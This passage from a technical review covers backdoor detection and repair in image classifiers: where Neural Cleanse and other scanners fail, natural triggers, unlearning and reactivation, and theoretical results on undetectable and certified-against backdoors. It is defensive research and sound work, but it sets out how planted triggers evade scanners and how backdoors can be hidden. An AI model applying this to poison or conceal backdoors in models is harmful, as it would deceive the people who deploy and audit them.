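| Neural Cleanse, Rah and Cho | Digits, 28×28 | 4 layers | 16×16 | 32.7% | Detected in 0 of 50 tests |
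| DECREE, Feng and colleagues | 32×32 | ResNet18, 34 and 50 | 10×10 | 9.8% | Detected 225 of 225 |
| DECREE, Feng and colleagues | 224×224 | ResNet50 | 24×24 | 1.1% | Detected 105 of 108 |

Expressing the limits as a share of the image instead of in pixels removes the effect of resolution, but they still range from less than 8.2% to at least 39%. One reason is that some models have labels that are easier to confuse, so two models that take images of the same size can need very different masks for their ordinary labels.

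### Failures that look like size effects

A scan can also miss a small patch that fits its assumptions about size. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on triggers that covered 3.5% of the image, a white square on CIFAR-10 and a white triangle on traffic signs. They used four large networks with 19 to 152 layers, and every backdoor had an ASR above 99%. For each combination of network and dataset, they scanned one clean model and one backdoored model.

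Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. In five pairs, it failed to flag the backdoored model. In the other two, both on traffic signs, it flagged the clean model as well as the backdoored one. The gap between the clean and backdoored models' scores tended to shrink in deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these networks' more abstract features make the search harder. With one model of each kind, the experiment cannot give reliable error rates, but it shows that Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when the trigger isn't large.

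The number of labels can cause a failure by arithmetic alone. With two labels, let the mask norms be s₁ and s₂, with s₁ smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both norms lie (s₂ − s₁)/2 from it, and this distance is also the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index is therefore

((s₂ − s₁)/2) / (1.4826 × (s₂ − s₁)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

whatever the two norms are. Neural Cleanse passes every model with two labels, even if the trigger is one pixel. With three labels, the index can exceed 2, but only if the target's norm lies almost three times as far below the middle norm as the largest norm lies above it.

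The outlier test also fails when a model has too many target labels, as happened on digits and traffic signs. Wang and colleagues found that the scan could detect target labels in one face model when up to 24 of its 65 labels were targets, and in the other when up to 375 of its 1,283 labels were.

The target label may even be missing from the model under test. Feng and colleagues trained three classifiers on top of one backdoored encoder whose target was a picture of the digit 1. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 for the digit classifier, but only 1.23 and 1.49 for the object and traffic-sign classifiers, which had no label for the target. Scanning only the traffic-sign classifier would not have shown whether the encoder was safe for reading digits.

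Scanners that do not look for a small mask first also miss some backdoors. ABS searches for neurons with a strong effect on one label. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, it failed when the attacker poisoned 11% of the training data, even though the attack success rate was nearly 100%. ABS assumes that a few neurons carry the whole effect, which Qiu and colleagues think is rarely true. Of the three scanners they examined (ABS, MNTD and Neural Cleanse), they found Neural Cleanse the most robust.

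### Small triggers in models that nobody attacked

The opposite error is to find a small mask in a clean model and take it for a planted trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined ordinary models downloaded from public collections. In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, it found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch in a deliberately backdoored ImageNet model, used for comparison, covered 4.6%, about five times as much.

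The natural trigger was a compact patch like the planted one, so a defender could not have told them apart by their outlines. Feng and colleagues had noticed that the patterns DECREE recovered from clean encoders were usually scattered over the whole image, while those from backdoored encoders were concentrated near the corner where the trigger was planted. The VGG16 example shows that a compact pattern does not prove an attack.

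The study found 315 natural triggers in 56 models, with at least one in each, while existing scanners found at most 65. These totals include language models and triggers that alter the whole input, so they do not show how often a clean image classifier has a small patch trigger. The study traces most of the natural triggers to the composition of the training data, with some influence from the architecture and the training method.

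Whether such a finding counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. An attacker can use a natural trigger just as well as a planted one, so the finding matters to a user deciding whether to deploy the model. Wang and colleagues similarly argued that the harmless labels Neural Cleanse flagged were useful warnings, because those labels were easier to attack than the rest. But a customer who accuses a supplier of planting a backdoor needs more evidence than a small mask.

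Natural triggers can also hide a planted one. If several ordinary labels have small masks, the median mask size falls or the spread grows, and the attacker's label stands out less. A scan could then miss a patch of modest size that it would have detected in a model with fewer natural triggers.

### Large evaluations

Most of the controlled tests used only a few datasets and networks. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested detectors over many rounds. Its final report, from February 2026, found that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Some rounds did not involve images, so this is not a success rate for image classifiers. According to the report, the method assumes that the trigger is small and has a consistent effect. The controlled tests fit both assumptions, since the scan had trouble with large squares and with all-to-all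 attacks, where the same patch leads to different labels.

A review from November 2025 covered 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 15 defences against five attacks. The number of attacks tested does not show how well a defence copes with triggers of different sizes and shapes. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse detected a 14×14 white square but missed a 16×16 one, although the attack was otherwise the same. An evaluation that used only one of these squares would have recorded either a success or a failure against BadNets, without showing how close the patch was to the size limit for detection.

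Attackers who knew how a scanner worked have built backdoored models that passed it. Even a test over many trigger sizes and shapes therefore measures only how the scanner performs against attackers who were not trying to evade it.

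## Does a wrongly reconstructed trigger still remove the backdoor?

A defender can reject a model that a scan flags, but sometimes has no other model for the task and no clean data to train one. The defender then has to repair the model, usually by unlearning, which means retraining it to ignore the pattern the scan recovered. This pattern often looks unlike the attacker's patch, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Wang and colleagues argue that a recovered pattern is close enough if it activates the same neurons as the real trigger. Veldanda and Garg tried the repair on a wider range of triggers and found that it often left the backdoor working.

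### Different pixels, the same neurons

To compare planted and recovered triggers, Wang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to each trigger. The attack still worked when the team set all the other neurons to zero, so the selected neurons were enough to produce it. The team measured the overlap between the two sets on the scale that Pang and colleagues used for masks, where 1 is a perfect match.

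For the unlearning test, they retrained each model for one pass through a tenth of its original training images, with the recovered trigger on a fifth of them. (The PubFig model needed all of its training images, because there were so few.) They then repeated the test with the planted trigger, which a real defender would not have, and with clean images alone. The ASR in the table is always for the planted trigger, in per cent:

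| Model | Neuron overlap | ASR before | After unlearning the recovered trigger | After unlearning the planted trigger | After retraining on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs | 0.89 | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 0.58 | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0 | 95.10 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 0.78 | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Trojan, square | 0.10 | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0 | 10.91 |
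| Trojan, watermark | 0.12 | 97.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results on the four BadNets models support the "close enough" view. Repair with clean images alone hardly weakened the backdoor, while repair with the recovered trigger removed nearly all of it and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points. How closely the recovered trigger matched the planted one still made some difference. The two face models had the lowest overlap between the two triggers and the highest ASR after repair, and on both, repair with the planted trigger worked better than repair with the recovered one.

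The Trojan models are only weak evidence that a wrongly reconstructed trigger can remove a backdoor. Unlearning with the recovered trigger worked even though it and the original trigger activated few of the same neurons. But retraining on clean images worked almost as well, so the recovered trigger contributed little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack depends on a few finely tuned neurons, which any retraining disturbs.

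The effect of a poor match is clearer with pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, instead of retraining the model. In the Trojan model with the square trigger, switching off 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's attack success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who could test only with the recovered trigger would have concluded that the repair had worked.

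A reconstructed pattern may also correspond to only one of several triggers. In the traffic-sign model with nine white squares for the same label, each round of scanning and unlearning targeted the trigger found in that round. After three rounds, the attack success rate of all nine triggers was below 5%.

### Why a partial match gives a partial repair

The arithmetic of the last layer gives a rough idea of when unlearning carries over from one pattern to another. Let w be the weight vector of the target class, and let x_r be a clean image with the recovered pattern on it and its correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is p·f(x_r), where f(x_r) is the list of features and p is the probability that the model still gives to the target class. A training step of size η subtracts η·p·f(x_r) from w. On an image x_o with the attacker's real trigger, the score of the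 target class therefore changes by

−η·p·(f(x_r)·f(x_o))

The product in brackets is large if the two patterns activate the same features and zero if they share none. The factor p approaches zero once the model ignores the recovered pattern, and further training then hardly weakens the real trigger, even if that trigger still works. Real unlearning changes every layer, so this is only a sketch, but it fits the high attack success rates that Qiao and colleagues sometimes found after unlearning a single pattern.

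### Nine backdoors and four defences

Veldanda and Garg assumed a user who downloads a model and has a small set of clean images. They planted nine backdoors in classifiers of digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces, and ran fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP on all of them. The table gives the seven models with a single trigger. An asterisk means that they had to tell Neural Cleanse the target label. The last column is not an ASR but the share of triggered images that STRIP let through when it was set to reject 3% of clean images. All figures are percentages:

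| Trigger | ASR before | After fine-pruning | After Neural Cleanse | Let through by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern on digits, all-to-all | 95.91 | 57.35 | Failed | 99.22 |
| Fixed noise on digits, labels left correct | 100 | 14.68 | 4.77* | 43.45 |
| Red square with yellow triangle, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.62 | 99.82* | 22.22 |
| Post-it note on traffic signs | 99.82 | 99.69 | 12.39 | 100 |
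| Colour filter on traffic signs | 90.06 | 45.5 | 28.99 | 99.95 |
| Sunglasses on faces | 99.98 | 95.97 | 38.09* | 10.34 |
| Lipstick on faces | 91.51 | 90.53 | 28.44* | 18.42 |

Neural Cleanse did well on the small Post-it note. For the sunglasses trigger, the recovered patterns looked little like the real one, yet unlearning still removed more than half of the attack's effect. The patterns must have had something in common with the trigger, but the attack still succeeded 38.09% of the time. Clean accuracy fell only from 97.89% to 95.74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the remaining backdoor.

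Unlearning had almost no effect on the CIFAR-10 backdoor, which needs both the red square and the yellow triangle. Veldanda and Garg attribute this to the assumption that a trigger is small and in one piece. That may not be the full explanation, because the mask in Neural Cleanse can cover two separate shapes and its size penalty doesn't favour connected pixels. The search may instead have found a change that led to the target label without activating the neurons that detect the combination. Unlearning would then have trained the model to ignore that change rather than the real trigger.

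Two face recognisers had three triggers each: lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses. When all three triggers led to the same label, Neural Cleanse reduced their ASRs to 0%, 0% and 8.67% respectively. When each had its own label, the figures were 30.79%, 0% and 95.68%, even though the defence was again given the labels. The ASR for the same sunglasses ended up at 8.67%, 38.09% or 95.68% depending on how the attacker had trained the model, so the trigger's shape alone does not determine whether the repair works.

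Once it had the label, the method of Qiao and colleagues, which unlearns a range of generated patterns, reduced the ASR of the sunglasses trigger to 1.88% but lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. The broader set of patterns thus removed the backdoor more thoroughly but also damaged what the model had learned about faces. Veldanda and Garg could not run this method on five of the nine models because those models' triggers did not have the single fixed size, shape and place that they say the method requires.

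Defences that do not reconstruct a trigger did no better overall. Fine-pruning brought the ASR below 20% on only one of the seven models in the table. STRIP detected most of the sunglasses and lipstick inputs but missed every Post-it note, the trigger that Neural Cleanse handled best among those it detected by itself. STRIP's failure on the all-to-all attack was expected, but it should have been able to detect the Post-it note, which always led to the same label. Veldanda and Garg do not explain why it missed the Post-it notes.

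### I-BAU: unlearning the worst change of a given size

If the recovered pattern only has to excite the right neurons, the defender may not need a mask or a target label at all. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, proposed a repair called I-BAU that looks for any small change to the images that makes the model fail. Such a change is known as an adversarial perturbation. I-BAU solves

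min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and yᵢ for the correct label of clean image xᵢ. The inner step looks for the one perturbation δ, added to every image, that does the most damage. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives the correct labels anyway. Since the search only tries to make the labels wrong, nobody has to guess which label the attacker chose.

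The simplest method, alternating between the two steps, gave results that varied widely over 20 runs. I-BAU also estimates how the worst δ shifts when the weights change and adds the effect of that shift to the gradient, which made the repair steadier.

On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the ASR of a white square from 98.28% to 12.30%, where guessing gives about 10%. Neural Cleanse reduced it to 8.76%, so the older method was at least as good on a patch. I-BAU did better against other attacks. When a picture of Hello Kitty was blended into the whole image, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 99.78% to 12.96%, compared with 33.96% for Neural Cleanse. For an all-to-all attack, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 85.02% to 10.46%, while Neural Cleanse reduced it only to 82.88%. However, I-BAU also lowered clean accuracy by 6 points in that case. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring the ASR of a single-target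 attack below 20%.

Zeng and colleagues write that their method assumes nothing about the trigger beyond a limit on its norm. That limit is still an assumption about size, since it restricts how much the image may change in total. In their tests, the limit, C, was 10 in the L2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white 5×5 square on a black background has a norm of √75, or about 8.7, and fits within the limit, but a 6×6 square has a norm of 10.4 and is too large. On a grey background, a larger square would fit. The defender can raise C, and they found that a large value did not noticeably lower clean accuracy.

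I-BAU did less well in later tests on Tiny ImageNet. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports an ASR of 95.92% for the standard BadNets patch after I-BAU was applied, and *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 98.31%. In both papers, I-BAU worked well against the same patch on CIFAR-10. Both papers propose rival methods, and they share three authors, so they are not independent of each other.

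### A separate perturbation for each image

Neural Polarizer leaves all the weights of the backdoored model as they are and inserts one small linear layer, which should filter out the trigger's features. To train this layer, the program takes each clean image x, finds the wrong label y′ that the model considers most likely, and searches for a perturbation δ within a fixed limit that pushes the image towards y′. The layer's weights θ then minimise the average of

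L(x, y) − λ₂·log(1 − s_y′(x + δ)) + λ₃·B(x + δ, y)

where s_k is the probability of label k. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second penalises it for giving the perturbed image the label y′. The third, B, is −log s_y − log(1 − s_k) for the most likely wrong label k, and it pulls the perturbed image back towards its correct label y.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* retrains the whole model but is more selective about the perturbations. If a triggered image fooled the old model and still fools the repaired one in the way the attacker wants, both models must give it the same wrong label. The program therefore looks for a perturbation ε that makes the two models wrong in the same way:

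εᵢ = argmax over ε in S of λ₃·L_adv + λ₄·L_share

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, L_adv is large when both models miss the correct label, and L_share is large when their outputs agree. The repaired model then minimises the average of

λ₁·L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) − λ₂·log(1 − p_ỹ(xᵢ + εᵢ))

where ỹ is the label that the old model gives to the perturbed image, and the second term applies only if ỹ is wrong.

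The two papers used the same network, with 10% of the training images poisoned and clean images equal to 5% of the training set for the repair. All figures are percentages, before and after:

| Repair | Images | ASR, BadNets patch | ASR, blended picture | Clean accuracy of the patch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Polarizer | CIFAR-10 | 93.79 to 1.26 | 99.76 to 0.41 | 91.82 to 88.93 |
| Neural Polarizer | Tiny ImageNet | 99.90 to 2.51 | 99.67 to 0.12 | 56.12 to 49.79 |
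| Shared adversarial unlearning | CIFAR-10 | 95.03 to 1.53 | 99.92 to 6.14 | 91.32 to 89.31 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | Tiny ImageNet | 100 to 0.53 | 99.71 to 0.06 | 56.23 to 51.52 |

Neural Polarizer also reduced the attack success rate of a warping trigger to below 1% on both image datasets, and that of an all-to-all patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 74.42% to 0.89%.

These results support the "close enough" view less than they first appear to. The perturbations probably do not reproduce the patch, since *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* allows each pixel value to change by at most 0.2, while a white square changes any dark pixel by much more. But when Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer on clean images alone, the patch's ASR still fell to 1.18%, so the perturbations were unnecessary against the patch in their tests. They were essential against the blended picture, whose ASR stayed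 at 99.63% without them.

The limit on perturbations may partly explain one failure. Wei and colleagues removed a warp on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet. The largest change the warp made to a pixel value averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, and they conclude that the method may fail when a trigger exceeds the limit of 0.2. But the limit cannot be the only reason, because the method easily removed the white square, which should also exceed it.

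Results for the older defences also differ between the two papers, even where the settings look the same. On Tiny ImageNet with the BadNets patch, Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 0.10% according to Wei and colleagues and 99.90% according to Zhu and colleagues. Accuracy and ASR were unchanged in Zhu and colleagues' result, so the scan had presumably not flagged the model. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left the patch with an ASR of 57.13% in one paper and 0.84% in the other. Differences of a few points between repairs mean little when results for a single defence on the standard trigger can vary this much between papers.

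### Planting a second backdoor as a defence

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023), plant a second backdoor that overrides the attacker's, rather than trying to remove the original. The defender needs the poisoned training set and control over training, so someone who has only a finished model can't use this method.

An existing detection method picks out a small share of suspicious training images, 5% in the main tests. Another program guesses the true label of each. If the guess differs from the label in the dataset, the defender puts a stamp on the image, a black 2×2 square in the upper left corner, and changes the label to the guess. Training then minimises the sum of three losses:

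E_D[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E_M[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E_M′[ℓ(f(x), y)]

D contains the clean images, M contains the attacker's poisoned images, and M′ contains the images with the defender's stamp. The network learns to respond to the trigger when it appears alone and to ignore it when the stamp is also present. Once the network is in use, the defender stamps every incoming image.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.93% for the BadNets patch, from 100% to 0.29% for blending, and from 97.53% to 0.67% for a warp. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point for the first two and by 2.7 points for the warp, whose poisoned images were harder to detect. The defender never reconstructs the trigger but has to find enough images that contain it. When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the images and the defender picked out only 1%, the BadNets patch still had an ASR of 78.72%.

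The stamp can also help detect triggered images. The model should give a clean image the same label with and without the stamp, so a change in label suggests a trigger. With this check, the system rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of triggered images in all five attacks, and rejected 2.83% of clean images in the BadNets test.

### Can the backdoor come back?

All these studies judge a repair mainly by the ASR, which only measures how often the old trigger leads to the old label, so it misses other errors the trigger can still cause. After *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, the blended picture had an ASR of 0.06% on Tiny ImageNet, but the model classified only 25.27% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.30% of clean images. Some of this loss may be because the blended picture obscures the object. With the BadNets patch, the two figures were almost equal, at 51.15% and 51.52%,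 so the model had recovered properly.

Two of the repairs leave the backdoor in the model. Neural Polarizer adds a layer and freezes the original weights, so removing that layer restores the backdoored model. Liu and colleagues say their stamp suppresses the attacker's backdoor without removing it, so the model should respond to the trigger as before when it runs without the stamp.

Repairs that change the weights are less certain to remove the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a low ASR does not prove that the backdoor's features are gone, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate the backdoor from what remains. The paper proposes two attacks on repaired models. The Retuning Attack measures how well a repair withstands attempts to restore the backdoor. The Query-based Reactivation Attack is more realistic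 because the attacker only needs to send images to the model and see its answers. The danger is greater if users later adapt the repaired model to new tasks, as they often do.

However, a backdoor that returns after more training may be a new one rather than a remnant of the old one if that training includes triggered images with false labels. Tran and colleagues needed only 250 corrupted images to plant a backdoor in a network trained from scratch. To show that the repair left something behind, an experimenter would have to train a model that never had a backdoor on the same images and find that the repaired model learns the trigger faster.

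## What can be proved when the trigger is unknown

All four positions assume something about the trigger: that it is small, that it resembles the triggers a program can draw, that it leaves a certain trace in the network, or that it covers little of the image. The third disagreement is whether a better method could do without such an assumption. Some mathematical results show that no test can work under certain conditions, and others guarantee a defence against every trigger within a stated limit. The standard white square often falls outside these conditions.

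### A patch that happens to occur in one class

Suppose that 50 of 5,000 training pictures of trucks show a small yellow square, and no other picture does. The squares could be stickers that a haulage company puts on its trucks, or an attacker could have pasted them into the pictures, without changing any labels, to plant a backdoor with "truck" as the target. The image files can be identical in the two cases. A program given only these files, or only a model trained on them, will then flag an attack with the same probability q in both. It therefore raises a false alarm with probability q if the stickers are real, and misses the attack with probability 1 − q if they are not. These error rates add up to 1, as they would for a program that ignored the data and guessed at random.

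Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a theorem. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make the model predict "tennis ball".

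The argument is weaker when applied to the usual BadNets attack, which gives the stamped images false labels. A person who sees a horse labelled "bird" knows that something is wrong, but only because they already know what horses look like. Relying on that knowledge means making an assumption about the clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with some feature when exactly k training images contain that feature. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more such image. The trigger must be strong at some k between zero and the number of stamped images, or the attack would fail. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one in that case.

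"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proves that its method finds exactly the poisoned images if the trigger is stronger than every equally common feature by a sufficient margin, and if a linear formula predicts the effect of each training image accurately enough. Solving the resulting problem exactly takes too long, so the paper approximates the solution by scoring each image, using 100,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. In a test with 1.5% of the images poisoned, removing the tenth of the training set with the highest scores and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%.

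The assumption failed in one of eight tests, in which 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the training set still contained so many stamped images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random 30% subsets instead. The method doesn't require guessing the size or shape of the patch, but the right subset size depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender does not know. It also requires the training set, so someone who has only a finished model cannot use it.

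### Spare capacity in the model

A backdoor also needs spare capacity in the model, so that the model can learn the trigger and still classify clean images correctly. Consider a linear classifier of handwritten digits, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every clean image, so its weight can take any value without changing the predictions on clean images. If an attacker brightens that pixel in some training images and gives them a false label, training can fit those images by putting a large weight on the pixel. The bright-pixel attack in *BadNets* relied on the same unused corner, though with a deeper network.

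*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines the memorisation capacity of a class of classifiers as the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true rule on clean images with probability 1. If the clean data occupy only s of the d input dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s for triggers that add a fixed pattern to the image.

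Manoj and Blum prove that an attack can succeed if and only if the capacity for the attacker's patches is at least 1. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once. The theorem assumes that there are two labels, that some classifier in the class is always right on clean data, that the learner chooses a classifier with as few training errors as possible, and that the patch does not change an image's true label. The number of poisoned images the attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so they can be a tiny fraction of a large dataset.

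The capacity can be 0. If the clean data fill a whole convex region and the classifier is a flat boundary through the origin, any tilt of the boundary mislabels some clean data, which leaves no room for a backdoor. Images do not fill a region in this way, since most arrangements of pixels never occur in a photograph. Manoj and Blum did not calculate the capacity of a deep network, but researchers have planted backdoors easily, which suggests that it is well above 0. The theorem therefore helps explain why attacks on ordinary image classifiers work, but offers little hope of ruling them out.

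Manoj and Blum also prove that a learner can either obtain a classifier that resists every allowed patch or recognise that the training set is corrupt. To do this, the learner must minimise the errors that the worst allowed patch causes, which can be too hard to compute. The learner must also know which patches the attacker may use, though not which one was used. In a trial on MNIST, they trained against small changes to the pixels, and the training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, as the theory predicts. They left the question of how well this detects backdoors in deep learning to future work. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the capacity theorem under similar conditions.

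### A game in which chance picks the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the complete model and one suspicious input. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a known class F. Each function returns 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
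3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

Neither player chooses the trigger x*, because planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x*. An attacker who saw x* first could make f the function with an odd exception at x* and f* the one without it, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

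With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

Here Θ(…) means equal to its contents up to constant factors. The VC dimension, VC(F), is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in F can assign every combination of labels. The defender can win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The winning method needs no description of the trigger. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, trains a new predictor on them and applies it to the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of containing any input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a vote among the predictions and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. A predictor trained on ordinary inputs is unlikely to reproduce a backdoor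 that affects very few inputs.

This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for every class that a program can learn efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is even easier than learning, because the defender only has to check whether the input ends up unusually deep in the tree. But if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the exception.

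A real attacker chooses one patch and wants it to work on almost any picture, whereas in the game the trigger is a single input chosen at random. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who chooses a white square, although the same voting method might work in practice. The guarantee's conditions are also hard to meet. Suppose a network has a VC dimension of ten million, which is plausible for one with about that many weights, and the constants in the formula are close to 1. For the defender to win 99% of the time, the backdoor could change the label of at most one clean input in a billion, and each vote would need some 200 million samples.

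### Undetectable backdoors and how an attacker can plant them

The strongest negative result applies when the defender has a model but no suspicious input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that a defender who can only query the model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. For one family of models, trained on random features, the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who can read all the weights. An attacker with the secret key can make the model misclassify any input by changing it slightly.

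The theorem rules out a scanner that works efficiently on every possible model, but the backdoor it describes differs from a small white square stamped on training images. The attacker in the theorem constructs the model with cryptographic tools, and the change needed to trigger the backdoor varies with the input. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the same paper shows that a defender can remove even an undetectable backdoor without finding it first, provided that the model meets a smoothness condition.

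Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether someone who only poisons training data can hide a trigger this well. The answer is no, and the proof is short. Let S be the attacker's set of training inputs, each marked as triggered or not. A defender who has a similar set of the same size can run the attacker's own training procedure on it. The result is a detector

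h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B checks whether the backdoor fires on input x. If the attack works, h recognises triggers with error rates no higher than those of the attack itself. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's training to install.

Kaneko's proof covers image classifiers as well as the language models in the experiments, as long as information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels. It does not cover a trainer who writes weights by hand. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide. This is the main difficulty with a BadNets patch, because a defender who had even a few stamped images could probably see the square. Kaneko shows that cryptography cannot protect a poisoned-data backdoor from a defender who has such examples, but does not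 show how to find the backdoor without them.

### Certificates for triggers with a small norm

A certificate is a proof that a defence works against every trigger within some limit. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's texture, position or shape, but still has to assume that the attacker stays within the limit.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof for a defender who controls training. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds new random noise to the images in each copy and trains a model on each. The models then vote on every test image. A faint pattern in the training images is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. The technique, randomised smoothing, comes from work on small changes to test images.

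Let δᵢ be the pattern that the attacker adds to training image i, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's. The patterns cannot change the winning label if

√(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the L2 norm and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The left side combines the patterns in all the poisoned images. If the attacker puts the same pattern on r images, the largest norm that the certificate allows shrinks in proportion to 1/√r.

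The guarantee compares the vote with the vote of models trained on the same images without the patterns but with the attacker's false labels. Weber and colleagues point out that an attacker can still do damage by changing only the labels.

On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 models and σ = 0.2. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the right side of the inequality works out to only about 0.49 at their confidence level. The certificate then covers a pattern with a norm of 0.1, the value in their tests, on at most 24 training images, while Tran and colleagues stamped 250 to plant their triggers in CIFAR-10. The ceiling of 0.49 also helps explain why the share of certified images drops suddenly to zero once the required norm becomes too large.

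Weber and colleagues tested RAB on triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model. With a faint one-pixel trigger, they could certify the correct label for 23.5% of the digits, 24.5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 15.9% of the ImageNette photographs. The share that RAB classified correctly, with or without a proof, was higher (42.9% on CIFAR-10). *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly concluded that the approach is feasible in theory but that existing methods of adding noise have limited effectiveness.

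### A small patch with a large norm

The L2 norm depends on a trigger's contrast as well as its area. Take a 32×32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1. A white 3×3 square on a black background changes 9 × 3 = 27 values by 1 each, so its norm is √27, or about 5.20. It covers less than 1% of the image, but its norm is more than ten times the RAB ceiling of 0.49 even if the attacker stamps only one training image. Other triggers compare as follows:

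| Trigger | Share of pixels changed | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, black to white | 0.1% | 1.73 |
| 3×3 square, black to white | 0.9% | 5.20 |
| 3×3 square, mid-grey to white | 0.9% | 2.60 |
| 3×3 square, each value changed by 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.52 |
| Every pixel, each value changed by 3 of 255 levels | 100% | 0.65 |

A defender who calls a trigger "small" may mean its area or its norm, and a certificate for triggers that are small in one sense does not cover those that are small only in the other. For example, a barely visible tint over the whole picture has a smaller norm than a single white pixel on black, but a much larger area.

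### Certified detection

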